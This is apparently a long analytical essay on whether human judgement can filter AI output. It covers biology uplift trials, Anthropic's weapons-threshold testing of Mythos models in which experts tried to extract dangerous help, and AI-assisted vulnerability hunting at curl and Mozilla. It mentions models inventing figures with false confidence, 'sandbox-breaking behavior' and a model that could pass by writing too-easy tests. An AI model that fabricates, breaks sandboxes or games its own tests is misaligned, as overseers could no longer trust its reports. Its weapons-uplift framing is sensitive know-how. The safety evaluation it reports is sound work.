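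Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences between tasks and between people. They estimated that access to AI models made success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and that there was an 86% probability that the AI models helped at all. The interval makes a very large average effect unlikely but is compatible with a doubling. The researchers ran this analysis after seeing the results, and it assumes that the tasks have something in common. For the core sequence, pooling changed a raw ratio of 0.79 into an estimate of 1.32, because the better results on other tasks pulled the estimate up.

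The model group also got further within the tasks. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the model group than of the comparison group completed each step except the last one in molecular cloning. These 21 results are weaker evidence than 21 independent ones would be, since anyone who reaches a late step has also completed the earlier ones. Still, they suggest that the models helped people get started, even on tasks the models didn't help them finish.

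### Sooner requests for materials

The best evidence on choosing comes from the molecular cloning task, in which participants had to decide which materials to request before starting any laboratory work. The model group submitted its first requests sooner than the internet group, but both groups requested the correct materials at similar rates. According to Hong and colleagues, the models often gave wrong answers about which materials to use.

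A later recount suggests that choosing among candidate materials was a bigger problem than the original figures implied. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the model group's conversations and laboratory notebooks. The original coding counted a request as correct if it included the right materials, but many participants had requested several candidates, only some of which were right. Rodriguez and colleagues instead checked what each person used in their last attempt before giving up or running out of time.

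| Molecular cloning, model group | People |
|---|---|
| Assigned to the group | 77 |
| Requested any materials | 60 |
| Requested the right ones, perhaps among others | 56 |
| Used the right ones in the last attempt | 33 |
| Also used a suitable method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Requesting several candidates is much like drawing several samples. Through these requests, 56 people got the right materials, which is a kind of coverage, but 23 of them used the wrong ones in their last attempt. Users in the Oxford medical trial similarly passed over correct answers.

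In total, 31 people ended with the wrong materials or an unsuitable method, and 17 made suitable choices but still failed. Someone with the right training could have chosen the right materials without doing any lab work, because the information provided was sufficient. If all 56 people had used the right materials and a suitable method, and had succeeded as often as the 29 who did, there would have been about 23 successes instead of 12. This estimate is optimistic because the people who chose well were probably also better at the practical work.

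Rodriguez and colleagues attribute much of the trouble to mistakes by the models. The users' judgement may also be at fault, because a participant who recognised bad advice could have avoided the mistake. The counts don't show how often a model gave the right answer and the participant rejected it. They also cover only the last attempt. Someone may have started with the right materials, made a practical mistake, and switched to the wrong ones because the first attempt failed.

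People who used the models more didn't clearly do better. The model group sent an average of 23 messages a day, or about 850 per person over the trial, though few would have been repeats of the same request. Hong and colleagues could test the link between use and success only for cell culture, because too few people succeeded at the later tasks. There, heavier use was associated with somewhat higher odds of success (odds ratio 1.39), but the interval ran from 0.71 to 2.73, so the data are compatible with anything from a moderate harm to a large benefit. Struggling participants may also have asked more questions, which would hide some of the benefit of asking.

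### Why the models didn't help more

Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may lack the background to recognise wrong or incomplete answers, or to know what to ask next. The trial didn't test this hypothesis. Nobody recorded how often participants accepted right and wrong answers, so the hit rate and false-acceptance rate can't be calculated.

The model group lost faith in the models between the second week and the eighth, while the internet group came to believe more strongly that models would have helped. Hong and colleagues note these changes as evidence consistent with the hypothesis. The loss of faith could also count against the strong form of the claim, because participants who couldn't notice bad advice at all would have had less reason to change their minds. The participants seem to have learned, perhaps from failed attempts, that the models were unreliable in general, which is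 easier than recognising a particular wrong answer before acting on it.

Another explanation is that the novices lacked hands-on skill. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, and a demonstration may well teach sterile technique better than text does. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), an earlier pilot with Los Alamos employees who had never worked in such a laboratory, starts from the premise that skill is often a bigger barrier for untrained people than knowledge. But lack of skill can't explain all the results. Cell culture requires sterile technique and an eye for healthy cells, yet more than half of each group succeeded at it. In molecular cloning, more people ended up with a wrong choice than made a suitable one and then failed.

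Participants may also have been poor at getting good answers out of the models. About 40% of the model group never uploaded an image, even though a photograph might have helped a model explain what had gone wrong. The true share may be lower, because the researchers couldn't export images sent to Claude and so didn't count them. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the 2025 models handled badly written requests much worse than 2026 models did. If participants did fail to get good answers, better judgement wouldn't have solved that part of the problem.

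Finally, the benchmarks that made the models look capable may have been a poor guide to how well novices would do in a laboratory with their help. Specialists write the questions in technical language, and the answers aren't tested in a laboratory. A high score may therefore reflect what a model can tell a specialist who already knows what to ask.

The trial can't separate these explanations, and several are probably true at once. The recount gives the most direct evidence that bad choices were an important cause, but only for one task.

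### What eight weeks of feedback bought

How much participants gained from being able to test an answer depended on how quickly they could try again.

Micropipetting came closest to being a task that people could repeat with little time or effort. About four in five people in each group succeeded, but those without models typically needed eight attempts, while those with models needed five. Attempts were quick enough that people without models could nearly catch up by trying more often.

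Cell culture took longer, and the models saved time on this task. Half of the model group had succeeded by about day 31, compared with about day 45 for the internet group. The average difference over the whole trial, including people who never succeeded, was about six days.

On the other three tasks, fewer than one in five people succeeded. Those who did typically needed only two attempts, so they rarely succeeded by working through a long list of possibilities. The rules allowed unlimited attempts, but participants had limited time. Some procedures took several days, participants had to make progress with cell culture before starting virus production, and RNA quantification only opened in session 23. Low success on these tasks partly reflects how little time people had to learn from a failure.

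Participants could also learn little from the results about why an attempt had failed. In molecular cloning, they could have their products analysed and get the results within 24 hours. But a wrong product could be due to the materials, the method or the handling, and each would need a different correction.

In the recount, 17 of the 29 people who made suitable choices (59%) still failed, so a failed attempt is weak evidence that a choice was wrong. Suppose that each attempt with the right materials and method fails at that rate, and that wrong choices always fail. A participant who thinks there is a 50% chance that his choice is right should still put the chance at about 37% after one failure and about 26% after two. Starting from the same 50%, a skilled worker who fails only one in ten attempts with the right materials and method could lower his estimate to 9% after a single failure. Laboratory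 skill therefore helps a person choose between answers as well as carry them out.

It is hard to tell how much of the participants' progress came from filtering answers in this way, because they were also practising. Someone who succeeds at micropipetting on the eighth attempt may have followed the same advice all along and just developed a steadier hand.

### The same feedback without an equipped laboratory

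Participants attended an average of 37 sessions, for a total of about 22,600 hours in the laboratory across both groups. Nine people completed the core sequence, so the total comes to around 2,500 hours per success, more than a year of full-time work. A single person who kept going might need less time because he would learn along the way, or he might never succeed.

Active Site also provided the equipment, materials and space for those hours. Hong and colleagues point out that the trial left out buying supplies and setting up a laboratory. They also simplified some of the tasks and didn't require participants to combine them into one project. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, puts the trial's cost at $1.9 million. One of its researchers helped run the trial. The figure includes the expense of running a study, so it isn't an estimate of what one person would spend.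 But someone working alone would have to pay for every failed attempt, and repeated orders or requests for outside analysis could attract attention.

A novice outside the trial would also have nobody to tell him whether he had succeeded. In the trial, the objectives came with precise standards, and trained staff measured the samples or checked the participants' own measurements. Without them, a novice would have to know what to measure, get access to the instruments and interpret the readings. Trying out an answer can replace the ability to judge it only if the person can judge the outcome, which is much harder with a tube of clear liquid than with a door that has to open.

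In other respects the trial was stricter than real life. Participants weren't allowed to study the tasks at home or ask anyone for help, and they had to stop after eight weeks. A determined person could study at home, ask for help and keep going for years. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case.

*From Protocol to Pipette* raises a case that the trial didn't cover, in which a novice uses a model to design an experiment and trained staff or an automated laboratory carry it out. The novice's lack of practical skill would then matter much less. Failures would also be more informative, since they would more often result from a fault in the plan. But staff who understood the plan might recognise its purpose. No trial with physical results appears to have tested this yet.

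### Evidence on newer models

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the trial with 2026 models. After learning the 2025 results, the forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues predicted a median success rate of 7% on the core sequence for the model group in a 2026 repeat, rising to 11% by 2030. A trial of the same size could hardly distinguish 7% from 5%.

Rodriguez and colleagues expect that future trials could find more uplift, because 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants. The first answer a novice gets would more likely be right, leaving him less to judge. Better answers alone wouldn't improve his practical skill, so some of the 17 people who made suitable choices and still failed might fail again.

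Trials like this are slow to repeat. METR reports that this one took four people more than a year, and that developers released four new frontier models while it was running. METR proposes running similar trials about every six months, alongside quicker tests of the models alone.

Two recent benchmarks, neither with human participants, test models on laboratory feedback. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 tasks in which models interpret raw data from routine laboratory work, where results are often ambiguous and experiments fail. A model that did this reliably could help a novice work out why an attempt failed, information the trial's participants often lacked.

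*LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave models the records of real laboratory projects up to a decision point and asked them to choose the next step. The two best models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41% of the grading criteria. The models interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. The criteria were based on the laboratory's actual decisions, so a sensible alternative may have lost marks, and each model attempted each task only once. One-sentence hints brought out knowledge that the models had failed to use. A specialist could often supply such a hint, but a novice would seldom know enough to do so.

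## Biologists and specialists judging a model's plans

Biologists with doctorates know far more about laboratory work than the novices in Active Site's trial, so they should be much better at spotting a model's bad advice, at least in their own specialties. In a trial that Anthropic published in April 2026, biologists from outside the relevant specialty wrote plans with a model's help, and their plans contained about as many fatal mistakes as the ones the model wrote alone.

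### What the biologists' judgement added

The trial appears in the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's report on its tests of the new model, which it offered only to selected partners because of the model's hacking skills. Participants had 16 hours over three days to write a complete procedure for a difficult virology task that scientists have already published. Graders checked each procedure for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the attempt fail.

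| Who wrote the procedure | Number | Average critical failures (of 18) |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview alone | 5 | 4.0 |

The biologists with Mythos Preview did significantly better than six others who had only the internet, so the model helped them. It is harder to tell what their own judgement added. The gap between 4.3 and 4.0 is too small to mean much, given that the group with Opus 4.6 did one failure worse than the group with the older Opus 4.5. The Opus 4.5 group had four days instead of three, but the same number of hours. But every run by the model alone scored at least as well as the median participant.

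The biologists at least didn't make the model's work much worse, whereas Scale Labs' novices often scored well below the models they consulted. The best participant had two critical failures, while the best run by the model alone had three. The difference might reflect good judgement, but the best of twelve people will also tend to beat the best of five runs by luck.

The biologists may also have contributed in ways the averages don't show. They may have corrected some of the model's mistakes and added others of their own, but Anthropic published only the totals. The model also had a wider set of tools in its solo runs, so those runs may have started from better drafts than the participants saw.

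More samples wouldn't help to get a procedure with no failures if the model kept getting the same steps wrong, and the five runs are weak evidence that it did. If the 18 failures were equally likely and independent of one another, and a run averaged four of them, about 1% of runs would have none, and a hundred runs would include a flawless procedure about two times in three. But the runs were probably more alike than that, since all five had between three and five failures, which would happen only about 8% of the time under those assumptions.

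Someone would also have to pick out the flawless procedure. The participants worked for 16 hours and handed in procedures with about four fatal mistakes each. Presumably they would have corrected any mistake they noticed and knew how to fix. Someone who misses four fatal mistakes in their own procedure will have trouble telling it from one with none. Even if they found the flawless procedure, they would have only a document, and Anthropic stresses that a large gap remains between a perfect written procedure and a successful experiment.

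### Gaps that specialists could see on the page

In a second trial, ten biologists with similar backgrounds each had up to 16 hours with Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic biological scenario. Outside experts graded the plans and rated none as both highly uplifted and likely to succeed. They found technical gaps in even the best plans.

Readers could find those gaps without running an experiment, but only if they specialized in the right field. A doctorate in another part of biology wasn't enough. The plans may also have had faults that only an experiment would reveal.

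The graders also found cases where a participant proposed something that couldn't work and the model filled in the details without correcting it. More samples would do little to prevent this kind of mistake, because every sample is likely to build on the same bad idea.

Anthropic also had more than a dozen specialists, including virologists, immunologists and biosecurity researchers, try to get dangerous help from the model. Most could work with it towards a plan they judged to have only narrow gaps, though closing those gaps still took substantial outside expertise. They rated the model's uplift on a scale from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert). The median rating was 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two of the biology experts gave it a 3, the level of a knowledgeable specialist, and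 nobody gave it a 4.

The difference between the two groups supports the idea that people need expertise to filter a model's output, but it is probably exaggerated. The specialists judged their own plans, while outside graders judged the biologists' plans. The specialists could also have produced a largely feasible plan without the model, so Anthropic gave more weight to their ratings of uplift than to the quality of their plans.

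### Help that seems greatest where errors are hardest to see

Several specialists independently concluded that Mythos Preview helped most where the user knew least. One cautioned that they might have this impression partly because errors are harder to recognise outside one's own field.

Both explanations could be true. A virologist probably does have more to gain from a model's chemistry than from its virology, but a person who can't see the errors will also think more of the answers are good. Suppose half of a model's answers are right in each field, and a specialist accepts 80% of the right ones in both, but accepts 10% of the wrong ones in her own field and 60% outside it. She will then find 45% of the answers useful in her own field and 70% outside it, although she gets the same number of right answers from each. Of the answers she accepts, 89% are right in her own field and 57% outside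 it.

The same specialist can have very different false-acceptance rates on two pages of a single plan, and a plan that crosses several fields needs several specialists to check it. Uplift studies that ask participants how much the model helped also call for caution, because the participants least able to judge its answers may rate it highest.

A model's confident tone can make its errors harder to see. The specialists complained that Mythos Preview stated speculative predictions as confidently as established steps. Chemists tested its successor, Mythos 5, and according to Anthropic, the model presented figures with equal confidence whether it had looked them up, interpolated them or invented them. The chemists could tell which only by working the figures out independently.

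The chemists also found that some of the estimates changed when they asked again. Anyone can spot a guess this way, but repeating the question doesn't give them the right number.

As of September 2026, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 almost never invents a citation but occasionally misrepresents what a real paper found. Anyone with a search engine can discover that a paper doesn't exist, but noticing that a model has misreported a real one takes some familiarity with the subject, or at least the patience to read the paper and the training to understand it. So although the model makes fewer mistakes, a novice is less likely to catch the ones that remain.

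### Why a model's poor judgement counts as reassurance

Anthropic's safety policy has one threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to produce known chemical or biological weapons, and a higher one for novel weapons. In April, Anthropic couldn't confidently say whether Mythos Preview had crossed the first threshold, so it applied safeguards in case the model had. Anthropic concluded that the model hadn't crossed the second, because it was weak at open-ended reasoning, strategic judgement and sorting promising hypotheses from poor ones.

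Poor sorting may work as a safety feature even in a model that produces ideas easily, because somebody has to pick out the workable ones. If neither the user nor the model can do this, a longer list mostly adds unworkable ideas, and a user who pursues them loses months and money.

A team that already has an expert can keep the model's useful work, such as condensing weeks of reading across several fields into one session, and discard the rest. The model's poor judgement then takes up some of the expert's time but doesn't stop the team. Anthropic acknowledges this, saying that the uplift is limited for groups that couldn't already develop such weapons and that it is uncertain how much the model would speed up groups with existing expertise.

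The reassurance is weakest for a "moderately resourced expert-backed" team, which was the policy's example of whom a model should not significantly help. Anthropic addressed this by interpreting the threshold as a major step change, like the one a team would get from continuous access to a world-leading expert. It conceded that, on a very literal reading, many existing models already gave such teams significant help.

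By June the company had rewritten the threshold, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the new version among the changes to its policy. A model now crosses the threshold if it can replace the scarce human expertise that is currently the main barrier to novel weapons, so that a well-resourced team no longer has to recruit one of a few world-leading specialists. The new wording is clearer than "significantly help", and it makes sense if those specialists are the main barrier. But a model could make an expert team much faster without replacing anyone, so the people best able to filter its output could gain a great deal before it crossed the threshold.

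Anthropic reached roughly that position with Mythos 5 in June. It judged that the model was near the threshold but hadn't crossed it, and that the model could probably speed up well-resourced expert teams and materially increase their chances of success. Anthropic still restricted advanced biology in Claude Fable 5, the public version of the model, and planned to give vetted users separate access.

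### Generalists who kept up with specialists

A harmless exercise with Mythos 5 is the best evidence against the view that filtering a model's output takes expertise in the specific field. Six biologists with doctorates, three of them plant disease specialists and three general microbiologists, each worked with an expert in using language models. Each pair had 16 hours to design a defence against a hypothetical crop disease. Two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model made up for the difference in specialist knowledge.

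In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the commentator thezvi goes further and reads the result as showing that access to the model was worth more than specialist knowledge. He thinks the model has probably crossed the threshold that matters, whatever the technical definition.

Six teams are too few to support a strong conclusion. If the two kinds of team were equally good, generalists would take the top two places one time in five. Every team had the model, so the exercise couldn't show how much specialists and generalists would have differed without it. Each biologist had a partner skilled at getting good answers, which most generalists don't have. The graders judged written plans that nobody tested on a plant. Still, if specialists had a large advantage in filtering the model's suggestions, they should have done better.

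In a repeat with Mythos 5.1, this time with two specialist teams and three generalist teams, the specialists instead came out marginally ahead. The graders couldn't reliably tell which plans came from specialists, and the strongest generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Anthropic and Frontier Design Group, which ran the exercise together, concluded that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise, and that the specialists kept a modest edge because they could spot small technical problems and steer towards alternatives. For example, the specialists noticed a tradeoff between resistance genes that the model hadn't mentioned.

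A grader may take only a few marks off a plan for an overlooked tradeoff that could make the experiment fail completely. In the virology trial, a single critical failure was enough to ruin a procedure. Graders who score overall quality may therefore rate generalists close to specialists on tasks where the generalists would fail much more often in practice.

The riskier exercises gave less reason to think that the model could replace expertise. Five teams, each with a biologist, an operational expert and a skilled model user, planned catastrophic scenarios with Mythos 5. They reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, but graders who tested the plans closely found critical gaps in every one. All five teams had also chosen the same broad option at the start. With Mythos 5.1, both experts and generalists found that the model kept returning to the same design however they prompted it, so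 a hundred samples from such a model may all be versions of one plan.

### The Mythos 5.1 decision and its critics

In July, between the two crop exercises, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 after running only automated biology tests. It didn't repeat the trials with people because it judged Opus 5 less capable in this area than Mythos 5. The next evidence on human judgement therefore came from the September tests of Mythos 5.1.

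Those tests gave clearer evidence than any earlier ones that verification ability matters. Anthropic observed that users who knew how to challenge the model's recommendations caught its errors more often, while others carried them forward. Anthropic's reasons for deciding that Mythos 5.1 hadn't crossed the threshold for novel weapons included the model's tendency to make mistakes that "require significant expertise to catch."

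In the same tests, Anthropic had some of its STEM fellows, who were not weapons experts, try to design a harmful agent with the model. The fellows found that it criticized weak ideas and helped them sort good options from bad, an ability the April testers had found lacking. Their plans were still only marginally feasible, and they said they had needed their own scientific knowledge to ask useful questions. But if models get better at sorting ideas, the reassurance will weaken for novices as well as experts.

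Much of this testing used a version of the model without its usual safety training, and Anthropic suspects this version was somewhat worse at judging ideas. If so, the tests slightly understated the model's usefulness. The company says the same weaknesses are easy to see in the released model, but that the problem modestly lowers its confidence.

Outside reviewers who examined the public evidence agreed that Mythos 5.1 probably falls short of the threshold. They mainly objected that the decision depended so heavily on the subjective judgement of a few experts, perhaps fewer than ten. Only three experts rated the model's help with chemistry. Two thought it comparable to a knowledgeable expert's, and the third gave it 0 out of 4.

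With panels this small, chance can decide the result. Suppose a third of specialists would give a model the top rating. A panel of three would include none of those specialists about 30% of the time, and a panel of nine about 3% of the time. If expertise is local, the mix of fields on the panel also matters, because three chemists from the same branch could all overlook a mistake that a fourth from another branch would see immediately.

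The reviewers also wanted an independent organisation to check Anthropic's conclusions about biology, as others had done for different risks. Frontier Design Group had helped run the crop exercise, but that isn't the same as reviewing the decision based on it. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and METR tested the next model before its release in November. That would answer part of the complaint if they examined the biology conclusions.

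Anthropic's public version of Mythos 5.2, called Fable 5.2, blocks most biology research tasks and passes them to an older model. Organisations can apply for the unrestricted version through a verification programme for the life sciences. The users admitted will mostly be trained biologists, who are better than most people at catching the model's mistakes. The model's poor judgement is therefore little protection against misuse by them, so preventing misuse depends heavily on the vetting.

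### Whether novices or experts matter more

Some people who study these risks think that trials with novices, such as Active Site's, measure the wrong thing. Experts know what to ask and can recognise a good answer, so they will benefit from a better model long before novices do. If developers wait for a novice to succeed in a trial, experts may already have had dangerous help for a long time. Past attackers often had scientific training. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which tried to make biological weapons and attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas, had members with graduate degrees in biology and chemistry, and the person behind the 2001 anthrax letters in the United States was probably a senior biodefence researcher.

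The reply is that experts are very few and need less help. Suppose that one person in a million would try to kill huge numbers of people if they could. That would be 300 of 300 million Americans, but only 0.2 of the country's roughly 200,000 biology PhDs. An expert would have to gain 1,500 times as much from the help as a novice for the two groups to add equally to the danger.

A long task can produce a factor about that large. The example below assumes a task with 18 independent steps that must all go right. The chances of success per step are invented.

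| Group | People with intent | Chance per step, without and with a model | Chance of finishing | Expected extra successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.2 | 90% → 97% | 15% → 58% | 0.09 |
| Novices, modest help | 300 | 50% → 60% | under 0.001% → 0.01% | 0.03 |
| Novices, more help | 300 | 50% → 70% | under 0.001% → 0.16% | 0.49 |

With modest help, the novices add less danger than the experts despite outnumbering them 1,500 to 1. With a little more help per step, they add over five times as much. So the number of novices isn't enough to tell us which group adds more danger. We also need to know how much a model helps them at each step, and Active Site's trial was too small to measure that precisely. The table also assumes that experts are as likely as anyone else to want mass harm and that everyone who wants it tries. Accounting for access to laboratories and materials would greatly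 increase the experts' share of the danger.

Even if novices matter more in total, testing experts first gives a developer an earlier warning, and it can then watch for the same gains among people with less training. But an expert's gain may be harder to detect. Someone who already succeeds most of the time has little room to improve on a pass-or-fail measure, so the benefit may appear only as time saved.

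Both sides also tend to treat "expert" as a single group. Anthropic's biologists would count as experts in the calculation above, yet they each missed about four fatal mistakes outside their own specialty. Far fewer than 200,000 people could therefore filter a whole plan. A much larger group, including people with a first degree in biology or chemistry, could filter parts of one. These people resemble the middle users who gained most in the earlier arithmetic, but most trials so far have recruited either people with almost no laboratory experience or people with doctorates.

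In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026). *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026) describes the users as several scientists and state-backed research groups. These reports suggest that the risk from trained users is real, though research that could support a weapon may have another purpose. They don't show that novices are a smaller threat, because a company that looks for dangerous biology will more easily notice people who know enough to ask for it.

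## Finding software flaws: expert reading, unchecked reports and automatic confirmation

A programmer with a hundred reports of flaws in a program can often test one by running the program, which may take seconds, whereas a biologist with a hundred written procedures has to run experiments to learn which work. The published evidence comes mostly from people who look for flaws to fix them. They distinguish an ordinary bug, which makes a program work incorrectly, from a *vulnerability*, which an attacker could use. A test can often show that a flaw is real without showing whether it is a vulnerability.

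### One expert and a hundred runs

In *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* (May 2025), security researcher Sean Heelan described an experiment with OpenAI's o3. He had found a vulnerability while checking part of the Linux operating system by hand. He gave o3 about 3,300 lines of code that contained it, asked for flaws of that general type, and ran the request 100 times. The model had no tools, so it couldn't test its reports.

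By his count, 8 runs found the flaw, 66 reported no flaw and 28 reports were false alarms. He doesn't explain why these add up to 102 rather than 100. Two runs may have produced two reports each, or one of the figures may be slightly off. Claude Sonnet 3.7, an older model, found the flaw in 3 of 100 runs, and Sonnet 3.5 never found it.

Most runs reported nothing, so a user had only about 36 reports to choose from. A report picked at random would have been right 22% of the time, compared with 8% for a run picked at random. Heelan had told the model to report nothing rather than raise a false alarm, and he hoped this helped but hadn't tested it.

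He then gave o3 about 12,000 lines of code and ran the request another 100 times. Only one run found the known flaw. If the true rate was 1%, a batch of 100 runs would miss the flaw more than a third of the time. But in the output of the other runs, Heelan came across a report of a similar vulnerability that he hadn't known about. That vulnerability has since received an official identifier and a fix.

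He put the ratio of signal to noise at about 1 to 50, so a report picked at random would have been right about 2% of the time. The hypothetical expert from the earlier arithmetic, with an h/f of 40, would be right about 44% of the time when accepting a report, and the novice about 3%. A reader who wanted to be 90% sure of an accepted report would need an h/f of about 450.

Heelan could get close to certainty because the reports pointed to particular pieces of code, and he could follow the argument through them. His judgement therefore made a chosen report roughly fifty times as likely to be right. It probably would have helped less on a program he didn't know. He had been studying this code for some time, and had already used the behaviour behind the new flaw to find an earlier one.

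He also missed useful information in the reports. The new report made him realise that his proposed repair for the first flaw was inadequate. When he went back to the first batch, he found that some reports already contained the better solution. He had been through that batch at least once without noticing it, and he doubts he would have read every report carefully enough to spot it among so many false alarms. We can't calculate his hit rate, because he may have missed other correct reports too.

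One commenter objected that Heelan had made the discovery himself, by reading through the model's false positives. Heelan, who verified the results himself in this experiment, replied that if you have some way to verify the results, it doesn't matter if 99% of them are nonsense.

### Reports that nobody had checked

People who couldn't check a model's reports could still send them to someone who could. curl is a tool for transferring data over the internet, with an estimated thirty billion installations. In April 2019 it started a bug bounty, which paid outsiders to report vulnerabilities. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty* and earlier posts, curl's founder and lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, described what happened when AI-written reports arrived.

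In the first five and a half years, curl received 477 reports. About 15% described vulnerabilities, 19% described other bugs and 65% described neither. The team could dismiss most of the bad reports within minutes. Bad reports that were long and well written took far more time, and Stenberg warned that too many of them could stop other work on the project.

In 2025, about a fifth of submissions were what he called AI slop, and the share that proved to be vulnerabilities fell below 5%. Some of the other reports also looked as though a model had misled the sender. Three or four members of the seven-person security team each spent between half an hour and three hours on every report. At that rate, fifty false alarms like the ones Heelan read would have taken the team between 75 and 600 person-hours.

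The senders lost almost nothing when they were wrong. The average reward for a valid report was about $1,220. If 5% of reports were valid, each report sent was worth about $60 on average, which is good pay for a few minutes of prompting. An unskilled sender's chances were presumably lower, because the 5% includes reports from skilled researchers. In effect, the senders had the maintainers test their reports for them. A malicious user can't do this so easily, because maintainers who confirm a flaw also repair it.

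Stenberg tried several remedies. According to the Linux news site LWN, he added a form that asked whether the sender had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. Bans failed because people could open new accounts, and public shaming helped only somewhat. The bounty ended on 31 January 2026, after paying more than $100,000 and uncovering 87 confirmed vulnerabilities.

AI may not explain the whole decline. Stenberg also blamed lower-quality work by people and a growing wish to find fault without helping, and he wondered whether earlier researchers had already found the easiest flaws. curl was also an unusually bad case. Comparable bounty programmes, such as those for Ruby and Node, saw no meaningful rise in reports.

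### AI-assisted reports from skilled researchers

While the team was struggling with slop, it also received AI-assisted findings that it valued. In September 2025, the security researcher Joshua Rogers sent a list of more than 200 possible problems, found mostly with ZeroPath, an AI-based code analyser. Stenberg (2025) wrote in *A new breed of analyzers* that the list led to about 50 fixes, or roughly 25%. Few items were complete false alarms. Many of the items that weren't fixed were minor points that the team disagreed with or didn't think worth changing.

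This 25% includes fixes of any kind, most of them for small mistakes, so it isn't directly comparable with the bounty's 5%, which includes only vulnerabilities. Through 2024, a larger share of ordinary bounty reports, about 35%, had described either a vulnerability or some other bug.

Review time is a better measure of the difference. Stenberg and one colleague got through most of Rogers's first list in a couple of days, while a single bad bounty report could take several people hours. Rogers had also presented his findings as possible problems, so the team could presumably drop them without an argument.

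ZeroPath, the company behind the tool, says that Rogers used the tool's results to propose 20 changes and then gave the maintainers the raw output, from which they made around 130 more. The maintainers, who knew the code best, therefore did much of the selection. The case shows that expert readers can get a lot of value from a model's unfiltered reports, as Heelan did, but it doesn't isolate what a skilled sender adds.

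The security company Aisle provides better evidence on that. Its engineers spent about a year examining curl with their own AI tools, and their work led to 35 published vulnerabilities, more than any other group or individual's. In *curl on OSS-Scanner* and neighbouring posts, Stenberg credits the skilled people behind the findings as well as the tools.

### The reports improve

The security reports that strangers sent to curl became much better in March 2026. *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) describes about twice as many reports as in 2025, nearly all written with AI, and 15–16% of them proved to be vulnerabilities. That share had returned to its level before the wave of low-quality AI reports, which counts against the idea that it fell because the easy flaws were gone.

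Ending the bounty may have helped curl by driving away people who were only after money. But other projects, which were not part of curl's bounty, saw the same change. In one of the accounts that the developer Simon Willison collects on his weblog, Willy Tarreau writes that the Linux kernel's security list went from two or three reports a week about two years earlier to between five and ten a day, most of them correct. The list had to bring in more maintainers to handle them.

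The improvement hasn't reached everyone. ITPro's *curl open source bug bounty program scrapped* links to a report that Google paused its open-source bug bounty because of automated submissions, the vast majority of which were invalid.

One likely reason for curl's better reports is that senders now often include a *reproducer*, a small test that triggers the flaw. Stenberg says that making one used to be a complicated part of a researcher's work, and now takes a prompt or two. SQLite, a widely used database, accepts bug reports from AI agents only if they include a reproducible test case. The security team of Django, a web framework, requires people who use AI to verify that the problem is real and reproducible. These rules move the work of checking from the maintainer back to the sender, who can automate most of it.

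### How Mozilla filtered a model's reports

Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* describes automatic confirmation on a much larger scale. Mozilla had earlier asked models such as GPT-4 to read risky code and report vulnerabilities. The results showed some promise, but too many reports were false alarms for Mozilla to expand the work.

In 2026, Mozilla built a *harness*, a program that gives a model tools and controls how it works. The model looks for a flaw in a given part of the code, writes a test case that should trigger it, and runs the test. The harness discards the report if the flaw can't be reproduced. Separate software detects certain kinds of memory error, so the result doesn't depend on the model's judgment alone.

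People wrote the tests for the programming benchmarks in advance, but here the model writes its own. A model could in principle pass by making the test too easy, so people have to set the rules. For some kinds of flaw, Mozilla let the model alter Firefox while preparing a test, but only within limits meant to keep the test realistic.

The engineers began with small experiments, watched the model work and adjusted its instructions. They then ran many copies in parallel, each searching one file, and added steps to remove duplicates, track the flaws and get fixes to users. They could swap in a better model once this system was running. Mozilla says a better model finds more flaws, writes better test cases and explains the problems more clearly.

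Mozilla's chart, as Willison transcribed it, shows between 17 and 31 security fixes a month in 2025. The number was 25 in January 2026, then rose to 61 in February, 76 in March and 423 in April.

| Source of the fixes in April 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, fixed in Firefox 150 | 271 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, fixed in other releases | about 37 |
| Other models in the same system | about 37 |
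| Other internal methods | about 37 |
| Reports from outside Mozilla | 41 |

About four-fifths of the fixes therefore came from models working in the harness. The other 78 or so were still more than twice the total for the busiest month of 2025, though some of the outside reports may also have relied on AI.

These figures don't show how much of the rise was due to automatic confirmation, because Mozilla changed the model, the harness and the number of people working on fixes, all within a few months. *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a Mozilla announcement that an earlier scan with Claude Opus 4.6 led to 22 security fixes in Firefox 148. April may also have been exceptional because the models were working through old flaws, some of which had been in Firefox for 15 or 20 years.

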